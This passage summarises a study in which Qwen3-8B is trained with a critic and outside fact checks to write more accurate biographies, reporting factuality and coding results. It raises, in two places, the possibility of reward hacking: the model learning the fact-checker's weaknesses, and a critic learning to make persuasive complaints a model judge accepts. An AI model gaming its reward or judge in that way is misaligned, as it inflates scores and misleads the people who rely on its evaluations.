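Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies, with Wikipedia as the reference. The share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every fact and 72.3% for a reward model. Their method used about 77,000 checks in training, while checking every fact took 439,000. The average number of correct facts per biography rose from 22.5 to 24.3 and the number of incorrect ones fell from 12.0 to 3.0, so the improvement did not come only from saying less. The same fact-checking system supplied the training signal and the final scores, so some of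 the improvement could come from the model learning that system's weaknesses. On programming benchmarks, Wu and colleagues' method had the highest average score of those compared, using 9% of the training data.

RLAC can find faults that no rubric writer anticipated, but it depends on a reliable outside check. Wikipedia can verify a date of birth, and a test can show that a program crashes on an empty input, but no comparable check exists for whether a story's ending feels earned. If a model judged the ending, the critic would be rewarded for any complaint the judge accepted, and it could learn to make persuasive complaints about good endings.
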